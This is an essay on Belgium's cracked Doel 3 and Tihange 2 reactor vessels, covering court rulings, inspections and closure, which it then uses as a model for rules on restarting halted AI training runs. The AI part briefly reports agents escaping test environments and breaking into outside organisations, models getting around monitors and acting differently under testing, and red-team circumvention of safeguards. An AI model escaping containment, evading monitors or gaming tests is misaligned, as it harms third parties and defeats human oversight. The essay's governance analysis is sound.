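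In their scenario, the reactor vessel fails below the main pipe connections, and steam raises the pressure in the inner containment building to two or three times its design value, tearing the building open. A quarter-scale containment model at Sandia National Laboratories had failed at about 2.5 times its design pressure, although the pressure there rose slowly. Water would run out of the broken vessel, so emergency pumps could delay the melting of the core only until their tanks were empty.

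Arnold and colleagues used results from FlexRISK, an earlier project on severe accidents in Europe, to estimate how radioactivity would spread. In unfavourable weather, a resident of Aachen would receive a lifetime dose 20 times the value in Germany's radiation protection rules. The dose in the first week would be high enough for the authorities to evacuate the area. Winds also made contamination more likely in Aachen and western Germany than in regions west of the plant.

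The factor of 20 should be read with care because the German value is a design target for accidents that a plant must be able to withstand, which by definition exclude a burst vessel. The study is good evidence that Aachen could be seriously harmed, which supported its right to sue, but it did not help answer the main question of whether FANC had been wrong to conclude that the vessel would hold.

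The court ruled for FANC on 3 September 2020, according to World Nuclear News' *Court backs Tihange 2 restart decision*. The Brussels Times' *Tihange 2 nuclear reactor does not need to be shut down* reports that the plaintiffs had argued, among other things, that the cracks could have been discovered during construction. AIB-Vinçotte had thought that many of them probably could have been, but missing them was a failure by the inspectors of the 1970s more than by FANC, which had already assumed in its approval that the flakes dated from manufacture.

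A missed flaw might also have mattered legally if it meant that the plant had never met the terms of its original licence. Members of the Bundestag raised this possibility with the German government in 2018. The government replied that only the Belgian authorities could say whether installing a defective vessel breached Belgian law, because only they had the licensing files.

The judgment came almost four years after the plaintiffs filed their case, when Tihange 2 had less than two and a half years left to run. By then the RSK had also dropped most of the technical doubts behind Germany's 2016 request.

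### Why Doel 1 and 2 needed an environmental assessment

Neighbours have a formal right to be heard when a state approves a new project that could harm them. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires the state to notify them, assess the environmental effects, consult them and take the results into account before it decides. The convention covers nuclear power stations and major changes to them. An EU directive on environmental impact assessment imposes similar duties, which national courts can enforce, but neither the convention nor the directive gives neighbours a veto.

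A case about two older Belgian reactors tested how far these duties go. Doel 1 and 2 were due to close in 2015 after 40 years, but in June of that year parliament allowed them to run until 2025 without first carrying out an environmental assessment. Two environmental groups, Inter-Environnement Wallonie and Bond Beter Leefmilieu Vlaanderen, asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the law. The court referred the matter to the EU Court of Justice in *Entscheid Nr. 82/2017* (Verfassungsgerichtshof, 2017), and the EU court ruled in July 2019 in case C-411/17.

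The EU court had to decide whether a longer life for an existing plant is a "project". In a 2011 case about Brussels Airport, it had held that renewing a permit is not a project if it involves no physical work on the site. But the extension at Doel depended on a modernisation programme of about €700 million, and the court treated the law and the works as a single project. Ten more years of operation and work on that scale carried environmental risks comparable to those of starting the plants for the first time. Belgium therefore should have assessed the effects before passing the law. It also had to consult the Netherlands because Doel is close to the border.

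Doel 1 had already stopped producing electricity when the law was passed, so this ruling also covered a restart. But it was a different kind of restart from the one FANC approved in November 2015:

| | Doel 1 | Doel 3 and Tihange 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the reactor was idle | Its legal lifetime had ended | Electrabel was investigating flaws |
| What allowed it to run again | A new law | FANC's approval under the existing licence |
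| Closing date | Moved back ten years | Unchanged |
| Physical work | Major modernisation | No comparable programme |

Under the court's reasoning, restarting a reactor within its licensed life probably requires no environmental assessment unless the restart involves substantial work on the plant. The main physical precaution at Doel 3 was warmer emergency cooling water, a much smaller change than a €700 million programme. Aachen did not raise the lack of an environmental assessment among its four arguments before the Council of State.

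The result is legally defensible but an awkward way to protect neighbours. The test depends on physical work and extra years of operation, not on new knowledge about a danger. Inspectors had found thousands of flaws in a part that must not fail, but this gave people across the border no right to consultation. They would have had a stronger claim if Electrabel had rebuilt the control room and asked for ten more years.

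An objector could have relied on the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public rights to information, participation and access to courts regardless of nationality. Its participation rules apply, where appropriate, when an authority updates a plant's operating conditions. FANC had attached new inspection duties to the restart, and Aachen argued that these changed the licence. Electrabel called them supervisory measures rather than operating conditions. On that view, the participation rules would not apply either.

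Access to information proved more useful, although it could not stop a reactor. In September 2017 FANC gave Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a Green member of the German parliament, documents she had requested about the manufacture of the vessels. She could use them as evidence when questioning her own government. The Bundestag's *Reaktordruckbehälter-Unregelmäßigkeiten und Verantwortlichkeiten bei der Errichtung der belgischen Atomkraftwerke* (2018) describes one of the reports at issue, on a December 2012 inspection at Tractebel. FANC's inspectors found that Tractebel had reproduced the factory records correctly, but noted "grey areas" in tracing one test certificate to another.

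The Doel 1 and 2 case also shows that winning in court may change little. The Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Entscheid Nr. 34/2020* (2020) annulled the law in March 2020, almost five years after parliament had passed it. To protect the electricity supply, the judges let the law's effects continue until the end of 2022 at the latest. Both reactors kept running, and Belgium had time to carry out the missing assessment.

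A government that sues can sometimes get a faster order. The Czech Republic took Poland to the EU Court of Justice for extending the permit of the Turów coal mine, near their border, without an environmental assessment. In May 2021 the court ordered Poland to stop mining while the case was pending. Poland kept mining, and the court fined it €500,000 a day until the two governments settled in 2022. Germany had no equally clear breach to rely on against Tihange 2.

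### Stopping the fuel

The Belgian plants used fuel from Framatome's factory at Lingen, Germany, and each export needed a German licence. Campaigners wanted the government to withhold these licences.

The legal argument centred on Section 3 of Germany's Atomic Energy Act, which allows an export licence only if the buyer will not use the fuel in a way that endangers Germany's internal or external security. Opponents of the fuel exports argued that running a cracked reactor 60 km from the border endangered that security. The environment ministry held that the clause protected against misuse of nuclear material and did not cover the operating safety of a licensed plant abroad.

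The wording allows the broader reading, but to apply it, German officials would have had to find that Tihange 2 was dangerous, while their government maintained that only FANC had the documents to judge. A ban might also have conflicted with the Euratom treaty, which forbids member states to restrict trade in nuclear goods among themselves.

Meanwhile the exports grew. Figures from the Bundesregierung show how much fuel went from Lingen to Doel and Tihange:

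| Period | Tonnes of heavy metal |
|---|---|
| 2010 to 2013 | 17 to 18 a year |
| 2014 | 6.5 |
| 2015 | 17.2 |
| 2016 | 69.4 |
| 2017 | 37.7 |

German fuel deliveries quadrupled in 2016, the year Germany's environment minister asked Belgium to take two of the reactors offline. The increase made the request look less serious, even though the ministry thought it could not legally stop the deliveries.

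In 2018 Germany's new coalition government promised to look for a legally sound way to keep German fuel out of foreign plants whose safety it doubted, but it never passed a ban. In September 2018 the export office had no new applications to export fuel to Doel or Tihange.

A ban on fuel exports from Lingen would have put pressure on Belgium only slowly. A reactor of this size uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, so in most years Lingen supplied less fuel than one of Belgium's seven reactors needed. Electrabel already bought the rest elsewhere, and a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already in its core.

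## Checking the approval afterwards: inspections, closure and vessel samples

No court or government had stopped the reactors, so the main check on the 2015 approval was the ultrasonic inspection that FANC required after the next fuel cycle and then at least every three years. FANC reported on four of these inspections, and each time it concluded that the flakes had not grown and let the reactor restart.

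| Reactor | Inspection | Indications not reported before |
|---|---|---|
| Doel 3 | Autumn 2016 | 309 |
| Tihange 2 | April 2017 | 70 |
| Doel 3 | June 2019 | 217 |
| Tihange 2 | December 2020 | None announced |

### Why the list of flaws kept growing

The extra indications at Tihange 2 became public after Jean-Marc Nollet, a Belgian member of parliament, questioned the interior minister. The total had risen from 3,149 to 3,219, according to *Weer 70 (nieuwe?) scheuren ontdekt in Tihange 2* (2017), an article by the Dutch anti-nuclear group WISE Nederland.

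FANC's *National Report* (2019) attributes the additions to a threshold effect. Inspectors list an echo only if it is stronger than a set level, and the same flake can return a slightly stronger or weaker echo from one inspection to the next. Analysts found the additional flakes in the 2014 recordings too. The echoes from some other flakes had dropped below the level. Electrabel kept those flakes in its safety calculations, so its list could only get longer, even if nothing changed in the steel.

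The government told parliament that the variations came from repositioning the ultrasonic equipment. This fits FANC's explanation, because a small shift in position changes the strength of an echo. WISE Nederland replied that if the measurements varied so much, they might not detect growth.

FANC's public statements were less precise than its explanation. In July 2019 it said of Doel 3 that "no new indications have emerged", according to Nuclear Engineering International (2019), although the inspection had added 217 indications to the list. FANC presumably meant that there were no new flakes. Engie Electrabel's *Tihange 2* (2021) uses almost the same words about the December 2020 inspection, so that wording is weak evidence that the list had stopped growing.

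### The dispute over Doel 3 in 2019

Framatome, the French company that had designed both reactors, wrote the 2019 inspection report. At first the public could read only 17 of its 89 pages. Stop Tihange Nederland, a Dutch campaign group, obtained a fuller version through a Belgian appeals commission, but 29 pages were still blacked out. The group's *Onjuiste conclusie in FANC rapport over ontwikkeling van scheuren in reactorvat* (2020) argued that Framatome's own figures showed the flaws getting worse. Ilse Tweer, the materials scientist who had criticised the 2015 approval, endorsed the group's analysis.

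Framatome had limited how much an indication could change after 2014. Its echo could strengthen by at most 6 decibels (a doubling), and its length and width could change by no more than a set amount. No indication exceeded the size limit, but five in the lower core shell exceeded the echo limit. Framatome analysed those five separately and concluded that none had grown.

For one of the five flaws, the echo recorded by one transducer had strengthened by 6.6 decibels since 2014. A second transducer showed a rise of 3.4 decibels since 2014 but only 0.9 since 2012. Stop Tihange Nederland objected to the comparison with 2012 because Electrabel had replaced the 2012 procedure as inadequate. The objection is fair, because a limit set in advance loses much of its value if analysts can choose another baseline once a flaw exceeds it. Framatome's better argument was that the flaw had not become longer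 or wider, since the first transducer measured it at 13 by 20 mm in both 2014 and 2019.

The overall trend matters more than the five exceptions. In the lower shell, two of the three transducers recorded echoes that were on average 3.2 decibels, or about 45%, stronger than in 2014. The campaigners asked whether a general rise across some 12,000 indications could be dismissed as insignificant. The rise is far too consistent to be chance, but a change in the equipment or its calibration could have caused it. That explanation fits the other measurements better than flaw growth does. The same two transducers measured the flaws as slightly smaller on average than in 2014, and the third, which had the finest beam, recorded almost no change in echo strength.

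Stronger echoes would also explain why so many more indications crossed the reporting threshold in 2019 and why so few of those added in 2016 dropped off the list. Only 25 of the 309 did, although many of the 309 had barely crossed the threshold in 2016.

FANC could have tested this explanation publicly by releasing the calibration data. The campaigners say FANC did not respond to the substance of their analysis, either in writing or in two telephone calls.

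### How much growth the inspections could detect

Between 2014 and 2019, the measured length or width of some flaws increased or decreased by up to about a centimetre. Framatome considered this consistent with the width of the ultrasonic beams and the 2 mm grid on which it took readings. For a single flaw, "no growth" therefore meant no growth larger than the measurement error, which was considerable for flaws that averaged 17 mm.

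The averages are more informative because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of flaws, and the average measured size did not increase meaningfully. This is good evidence against the widespread growth that Bogaerts and Macdonald had feared from hydrogen in the cooling water, but it cannot rule out that individual flakes grew by a few millimetres.

Growth on that scale would have mattered little for a typical flake. The force on a crack rises roughly with the square root of its size, so growth from 17 to 20 mm would increase that force by only about 8%.

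### Restarts before the full analysis, and a late inspection

FANC allowed Electrabel to request a restart once it had analysed part of the results, and gave it three months after the restart to finish the analysis. World Nuclear News' *Belgian reactor vessels show no new inclusions* reports that the full analysis for Doel 3 confirmed the partial one. In 2019 FANC cleared Doel 3 to restart on 23 July, nine days before the date on Framatome's report.

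As in 2013, the reactors restarted before all the evidence was available. The risk was smaller this time, because Electrabel was repeating a measurement and needed only weeks or months to finish. But waiting for the results would also have meant a shorter delay than in 2013, when Electrabel still had to prepare and irradiate samples.

Tihange 2 missed the three-year limit for its inspection, which was due by April 2020 but took place in December. Stop Tihange Nederland called the delay unacceptable. The reactor had stood idle for almost a year since the previous inspection, so it had run for only about two years and eight months. If flakes can grow only during operation, the delay added little risk, but FANC had set the limit in calendar years, not operating time.

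Electrabel says that inspections continued at both reactors until they closed, but gives no dates. For Doel 3, the three-year mark after the June 2019 inspection fell in June 2022, about three months before the reactor shut down.

### The damaged concrete

The long stop at Tihange 2 was due to problems with bunker concrete, not the vessel. In October 2017 inspectors at Doel 3 found damaged concrete on the underside of a bunker roof. The bunker shelters emergency generators and pumps that must survive an aircraft crash. Steam released through safety valves below the roof had caused the damage. When workers uncovered the concrete, they found that some of the steel reinforcement had been in the wrong place since construction.

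Three other Belgian reactors, including Tihange 2, had similar faults. FANC rated the problem at level 1 on the international scale of nuclear events, which runs from 0 to 7. Repairs at Tihange 2 began during a planned outage in July 2018, and Electrabel added a second roof plate. FANC approved the restart in June 2019.

Like the flakes, the misplaced steel in the roof was a construction fault that nobody had noticed for decades. The 2015 approval covered only whether the vessels were strong enough, so it offered no protection against such a fault. The roof was also easier to deal with, because workers could restore its strength, whereas Electrabel could only calculate whether a flaked vessel was strong enough.

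### Closure on the planned dates

Doel 3 shut down permanently on 24 September 2022 and Tihange 2 on 1 February 2023, according to FANC's *National Report* (2025). The phase-out law, rather than the flaws, set the deadlines.

By then many Belgian politicians wanted more nuclear power because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices. In March 2022 the government decided to seek a ten-year extension for the two youngest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3. Shortly before Doel 3 closed, the interior minister, Annelies Verlinden, asked whether its dismantling could be postponed, which would have kept a later restart possible.

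Running either flaked reactor past the age of 40 would have required a new safety case, because FANC had approved operation only until then. Ten more years would have exposed the steel to about 25% more radiation, which raises the two radiation terms in Electrabel's formula by about 14%. If the steel in Doel 3's worst shell had a reference temperature near 0°C when new, the extra radiation would have raised that temperature by about 11°C, out of a remaining margin of 16.8°C.

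### What the years without an accident show

After the second restart, the two reactors ran for about 12 years combined, not counting the long stops for concrete repairs. Neither vessel failed. FANC had predicted this, but the outcome would probably have been the same even if FANC had badly underestimated the risk.

If each vessel had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, which would be far too high for a component with no backup, the chance of 12 reactor-years without a failure would still be almost 99%. Someone who initially considered that risk and zero risk equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the higher risk only from 50% to 49.7% after 12 reactor-years without a failure.

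Normal operation also did not test the RSK's doubts, which concerned accidents that chill the vessel, because neither reactor had such an accident. The repeat inspections are better evidence for the approval than the absence of an accident because they could have revealed widespread growth of the flaws long before a vessel failed, although they could not measure how brittle the steel had become.

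### Samples from the vessels

In 2017 WISE Nederland argued that only destroying a vessel for testing could settle whether the flakes were growing. Samples from that vessel could also have shown directly how brittle its steel had become. After the reactors closed, such tests would no longer have meant losing a working vessel.

In the winter of 2024–2025, Engie cut samples from the Doel 3 vessel and then the Tihange 2 vessel at the request of FANC and NIRAS, the Belgian agency for nuclear waste. The Brussels Times' *Reactors in Doel and Tihange unlikely to be restarted after vessel sampling* (2026) reports that the samples were taken to measure radiation levels in different parts of the vessels, so that the waste could be classified and treated. The article does not mention any tests of the steel's toughness.

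Such tests could answer questions that the safety case had to leave open. Laboratories can measure toughness on pieces of steel only about a centimetre across, though they need shielded rooms to handle radioactive samples. The most useful pieces would come from the streaked steel around the flakes in Doel 3's lower shell and Tihange 2's upper shell. Samples from elsewhere in the vessels could be suitable for classifying waste without providing any information about the flaked steel.

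| Test | Assumption it would check |
|---|---|
| Toughness of the irradiated steel between flakes | That radiation damaged the vessels no more than VB395 |
| Chemistry of the streaks | That Electrabel had not underestimated their phosphorus content |
| Cutting open flakes and measuring them | That ultrasound had sized the flaws correctly |
| Tension left in the steel under the cladding | That the forces on shallow flakes were as low as calculated |

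A result like that of KS02, the German forging that aged normally, would show that the safety case had been too pessimistic, while a result like that of VB395 would confirm it. A worse result would mean that the reactors had run with less margin than FANC required, even though nothing went wrong.

The samples already taken may be too small or come from the wrong places, but Engie could cut more from the vessels until it dismantles them. With both reactors closed, neither Electrabel nor FANC needs the answer for a licensing decision, though it would still be useful to operators of other vessels with similar flaws.

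### Another restart?

The sampling became controversial because Belgium changed its energy policy again. In May 2025 parliament removed the closing dates for reactors and the ban on new ones. In April 2026 the government began talks with Engie on taking over all seven reactors, along with their staff and dismantling costs. It is examining whether some of the closed reactors could run again.

Doel 3 and Tihange 2 are now highly unlikely to run again. In September 2026 the newspaper La Libre Belgique reported that the cuts made to take samples from the vessels had left both reactors unusable unless someone replaced the vessels, which it said nobody had ever done. Engie replied that it had taken the samples before the takeover talks began. The energy minister's office said it was still assessing the condition of the reactors.

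The Belgian government and Engie missed target dates of 1 October and 4 November for a deal. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that they then set a new date of 12 December but still had significant differences, especially over price. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws for a compulsory takeover if the talks fail. Even with a deal, only two reactors, and possibly a third, may be suitable for a longer life, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal* (2026).

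Replacing a reactor vessel would be major construction work, so under the EU court's reasoning on Doel 1 and 2, Belgium would probably have to consult its neighbours before restarting a reactor with a new vessel. Belgium held cross-border consultations in 2023 on extending the operating lives of Doel 4 and Tihange 3.

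## Writing restart rules for a halted AI activity that other states fear

Belgium's neighbours could question the restart of Doel 3 and Tihange 2, but no rule delayed the restart until they had finished. A similar dispute could arise if a government halts the training of an advanced AI model and later lets it resume. Training is the long computation that produces a model's weights, which are stored as a file of numbers. Anyone with that file and enough computer chips can run the model.

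The restart clause must specify who is told about the halt, what evidence they see, what test the developer must pass and who reviews the result. It must also state whether an objection keeps the halt in force and when the approval expires.

### What existed in December 2026

None of the main laws and agreements covers the restart of a training run, though a few come close.

In June 2026 the US government halted and then released two AI models that had already finished training. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the US company Anthropic had just launched. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find and potentially exploit software flaws. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top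 models* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 30 June the government had lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 returned to the public, but Mythos 5 returned only to US organisations with government approval. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) mentions no role for any foreign government in either decision.

The European Commission has more power than most outsiders over AI built outside the EU. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. The Commission can investigate a company and fine it up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

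Its first big case concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January.

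The case may depend on the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the Commission cannot regulate testing because of it, but people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The wording of Article 2(8) supports the lawyers when a model is not yet on sale, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Training comes even earlier than testing, so if their reading prevails, the Commission could do little about a restarted run until the developer offered the finished model in Europe. The Commission would then have more leverage than Germany had over Tihange 2, but the weights would already exist.

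In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration of 9 November 2026, developers promise mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". The text contains no rule for ending a shutdown. It also sets no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, among them France, Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Stanciuc counted six states and ten companies.

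In September 2026, leaders from 20 states and the Commission's president proposed something closer to a forum for restart disputes. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A worried neighbour could object at such a meeting, but the meeting would not by itself delay a restart.

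The draft treaties published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, go further. *Article IV*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, requires a state that discovers a training run above a set size to halt it and report it to the treaty's international body, the ISIA. The run "may only resume with approval from the ISIA", but the sentence gives no criteria for approval. Runs below 10²² arithmetic operations need no permission, and two thirds of the ISIA's Executive Council can authorise exceptions for specific activities.

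The same article keeps information about declared runs from the other parties unless the ISIA finds a violation. If that secrecy also covered a halted run, a neighbour might see none of the evidence behind a lawful restart and would have to trust the ISIA, much as the Dutch government trusted FANC.

Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) concede in the July version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The same month, staff from rival AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" AI development (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

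### How far the reactor comparison holds

| | Reactor vessel | AI training run | Effect on the objecting state's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Agreed figure of 132°C for RTNDT | No agreed figure for dangerous capability | Stronger claim to see the evidence, weaker claim that the host broke a rule |
| Distance | Risk falls with distance | Harm may reach any country | Stronger, but every state has the same claim |
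| Copying | Nobody can copy a reactor | Anyone with access can copy the weights | Stronger before training ends, weaker afterwards |
| Alternatives | Closing a reactor removes most of its risk | A rival may build a similar model | Weaker, because a halt prevents less |
| Evidence | Operator could publish its safety case | Some results are secret or dangerous | Stronger claim to confidential access, weaker claim to publication |

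The most important problem is that AI has no agreed limit, whereas Germany and Belgium at least argued over margins set by one engineering code. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still calling for common standards to measure what models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without an agreed limit, neither an objecting state nor the host state can show whether a model is within it. The host should bear the consequences of this uncertainty, because its developer holds the evidence and wants to resume.

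Distance limited the nuclear dispute. Aachen could cite its proximity to Tihange and the wind pattern, while nobody in Portugal sued over the reactor. An AI agent that breaks into computers, or a model that helps someone design a pathogen, could do harm on another continent. Distant states therefore have a real interest in the restart, but a power over restarts designed for one neighbour might end up with more than a hundred governments.

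A regulator can shut a faulty reactor years after approving it, as long as nothing has gone wrong in the meantime. Late objections to an AI model are much less useful if someone has already stolen or published its weights, because closing the original developer's data centre does not remove the copies.

If other models can already do what a state fears, stopping one run protects that state only a little. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recounts Anthropic's June 2026 statement that the flaw behind the US order was already reproducible in rival systems. An objecting state should therefore have to explain what this particular run would add to the danger.

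The same article's claim, "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor," is largely right about finding a hidden training run, because chips and data are easier to disperse than a reactor. It is much less convincing once the host lets reviewers in. They can run the halted model thousands of times without changing it, whereas nobody could cut steel from the Belgian vessels without ruining them.

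They would still be testing a substitute. The approval concerns the model that training will produce, but only an unfinished version exists on the day of the decision. That version stands in for the finished model as VB395, the rejected forging, stood in for the vessel steel, and the finished model may behave quite differently. Unlike steel, it may also behave differently when someone is testing it. The September call by world leaders mentions AI systems that circumvented testing safeguards.

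### Who learns of the halt and what they see

Foreign governments might not notice a halt. The most capable models are often unreleased, as Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, so a developer could stop and restart one without any outside user seeing a change. Under the clause, the duty to notify should therefore begin on the day of the halt rather than the day someone proposes a restart.

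The rules also have to define which halts count. Developers stop training for routine reasons such as broken hardware. If every stop set off an international procedure, they would avoid stopping or call it something else. A workable rule would cover halts that a regulator orders and voluntary halts after listed events, such as a model escaping its test environment or the theft of its weights. The notice should give the reason for the halt, the share of the run completed and the questions the host wants answered before a restart.

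States at any distance can be exposed, so one list of recipients may not be enough. All parties could receive the notice, with the full evidence going only to those that accept secrecy rules. This would favour states with experts to send. Small states would probably have to rely on a neighbour's experts, as Luxembourg relied on Germany's in 2016.

The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format. The people who want to restart the activity may also decide what is sensitive, so they could withhold a lot. Some secrecy is justified. A report that explains exactly how testers got a model to give weapons advice could help someone else do the same, and details of the training method are very valuable to competitors.

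The public version can still contain the questions, the pass marks, the scores and any dissent. Reviewers can read the rest in a secure room. The host should publish a list of what it has withheld and why, and a separate list of tests that nobody has done. Withheld material and missing tests both contributed to the RSK's "not confirmed" in 2016, and an outsider should be able to tell them apart.

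### What test the developer must pass

A limit on computing power is the easiest test to write, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that its draft sets thresholds in arithmetic operations. But counting operations does not directly measure an AI system's capability, just as counting the neutrons that have hit a reactor vessel does not directly measure how brittle its steel has become. The same neutron dose did far more damage to VB395 than to the German forging KS02. Similarly, better data and algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same amount of computing.

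The researcher Lennart Finke has looked most closely at how limits on AI should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none lists specific conditions under which the whole treaty ends. Most concentrate on what happens if one state wants to leave. Finke then graded several conditions that could relax a limit on AI:

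| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves each state's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents have occurred | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and preparedness have advanced | High | Medium | Medium |

Finke ranks tracking the real risk first, preserving each state's freedom second, and ease of verification third. Verification should rank higher in a dispute between a host and a suspicious neighbour, because a test whose result only one side can interpret would not resolve it. But the conditions that are easiest to verify can provide almost no evidence about the risk. Finke calls the absence of incidents "weak evidence", and it is even weaker for a halted model, which has little chance to cause an incident while nobody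 is running it.

Finke quotes the conditions in MIRI's 2025 draft, one of which is an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", meaning methods that make an artificial superintelligence act as people intend. A restart should depend on whether these methods work, but the clause doesn't define consensus well enough to settle that. The text would have to name the experts and state how many must agree. Otherwise, a hopeful government could announce a consensus while a fearful one denied it for years.

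The definitions of terms can also cause trouble. A US executive order of September 2026 gives "super intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence". Bello objects that a term covering every AI system can no longer mark the point where closer checks begin. A restart clause should describe abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer without help, instead of using terms like "super intelligence".

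Even a specific test needs a stated level of effort. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A clause requiring that no tester succeed therefore means little unless it specifies who tries, for how long and with what access.

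The rules for restarting a single halted run should start with the question that caused the halt. If a model got around its monitor, the developer should show that a new monitor catches such attempts. The regulator should set the pass mark before seeing the results, which FANC failed to do for the irradiated steel.

The regulator can then sort the remaining tests by whether they need more training. Tests that work on the halted version should come before the restart, because further training adds risk without helping to answer their questions. Belgium made the mistake of deferring its irradiation test until after the restart. Tests of how the model changes as it grows have to wait until training resumes, and the regulator should set a fixed point at which training stops again.

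### Who reviews the result

The host state's own regulator knows the developer and can compel answers, but it may also want its country to beat others in developing AI. An international body would be less partial, though nobody has built one for this. Finke considers a council of experts but sees a problem with asking it whether AI is safe enough overall. The council and the governments may disagree about how much risk to accept, or care about different harms, and governments would then resent losing the decision. Asking the council narrower questions avoids some of this, because engineers can judge whether a monitor worked and leave ministers to decide whether a 2% failure rate is tolerable.

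The Paris Call includes a general commitment to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but developers need to support outside evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. A developer could therefore sign the Call and still choose its own evaluators.

FANC chose all its outside reviewers itself. A restart clause could instead let each objecting state, or a group of them, name one member of the review panel, and let the host reject nominees only for listed conflicts of interest. The panel still would not be neutral, and a state might nominate someone whose real job is to collect trade secrets. But objections from reviewers who have seen the evidence are more useful than objections from ministries without access to it.

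### What an objection does

| Power | Benefit | Cost | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Lets other states prepare | They cannot check the host's claims | Host sends the notice late or leaves out the awkward part |
| Own review | May find errors that the host missed | More people see secrets, and staff must answer questions | Objecting state hunts for technology; host answers slowly |
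| Fixed delay | Lets a review finish before training resumes | Holds up safe restarts as well | Objecting state delays a competitor; host stalls until the time runs out |
| Veto | Prevents a restart against an exposed state's will | One state can block safe work for good | Objecting state demands trade concessions; developers conceal halts |

Belgium's neighbours had at least notice from 2012, and notice is more useful for AI. If a government knows that training is about to resume on a model with strong hacking skills, it can warn banks and power companies to fix known weaknesses, though it still can't tell whether the restart is sound.

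A right of review helps with that only if it includes access to the model and deadlines for answers. The German experts waited almost five years to settle one question about cooling water. The answer could still be useful after that long because the reactors had years left to run and Belgium could have stopped them at any time. If a training run has only weeks left, a review that takes months would finish after the model had been trained.

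A fixed delay solves this timing problem. The US framework gives the government up to 30 days to vet advanced models before a public release, although AP notes that participation is voluntary. Foreign experts who start with less knowledge would need longer. Sixty days seems a reasonable first guess for the time needed to read the evidence, run some tests and get one missing test done.

Finke assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months, so a 60-day pause would use up more than a quarter of that lead, or a larger share if the gap has since narrowed. The developer can use the chips for other work during the pause, but the run itself makes no progress.

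Some limits would make the delay harder to abuse. All objecting states should share one period, so that they cannot prolong the delay by objecting one after another. For each objection, the state should identify a gap in the evidence and the document or test that would close it, and the delay should end early once the host has closed every gap. Germany's 2016 request had no such end point. A new delay should require new evidence.

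When the time runs out, the host's regulator would decide and publish its answer to each objection. A state that expects catastrophe will find this inadequate. It can argue that a mistaken restart might do irreversible harm, which is worse than the time lost to a mistaken halt. If the danger is great enough, even a small chance of error could justify a veto.

Giving each state a veto would let the one most opposed to a restart decide, and that state is not necessarily the best informed. If 20 states each had a veto, and each independently had a 5% chance of blocking a given restart for reasons unrelated to safety, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Requiring a two-thirds majority to approve a restart, as MIRI's draft does for exceptions to its training rules, would let states block a restart collectively without letting any single government do so.

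A veto would also discourage halts. Electrabel might have hesitated to stop its reactors in 2014 if three foreign governments could then have kept them shut. An AI developer that has just seen something alarming in a test should not have to worry that a one-week halt could become permanent. A 60-day delay could discourage halts too, but its known length makes it much easier to accept.

For an ordinary halted run, a right of review combined with one fixed delay therefore looks best. The case for a collective veto is stronger for a run that could plausibly lead to superintelligence. Article I of MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would address that danger by banning the development of superintelligence altogether.

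### When the approval expires

An approval for AI training should last a much shorter time than the years FANC gave the reactors. An expiry date alone is not enough, because a developer with more chips can do a year's planned training in a few months. The approval should lapse on a set date or after a stated amount of computing, whichever comes first. It should also lapse if the developer changes the training method or a new incident casts doubt on the evidence behind it.

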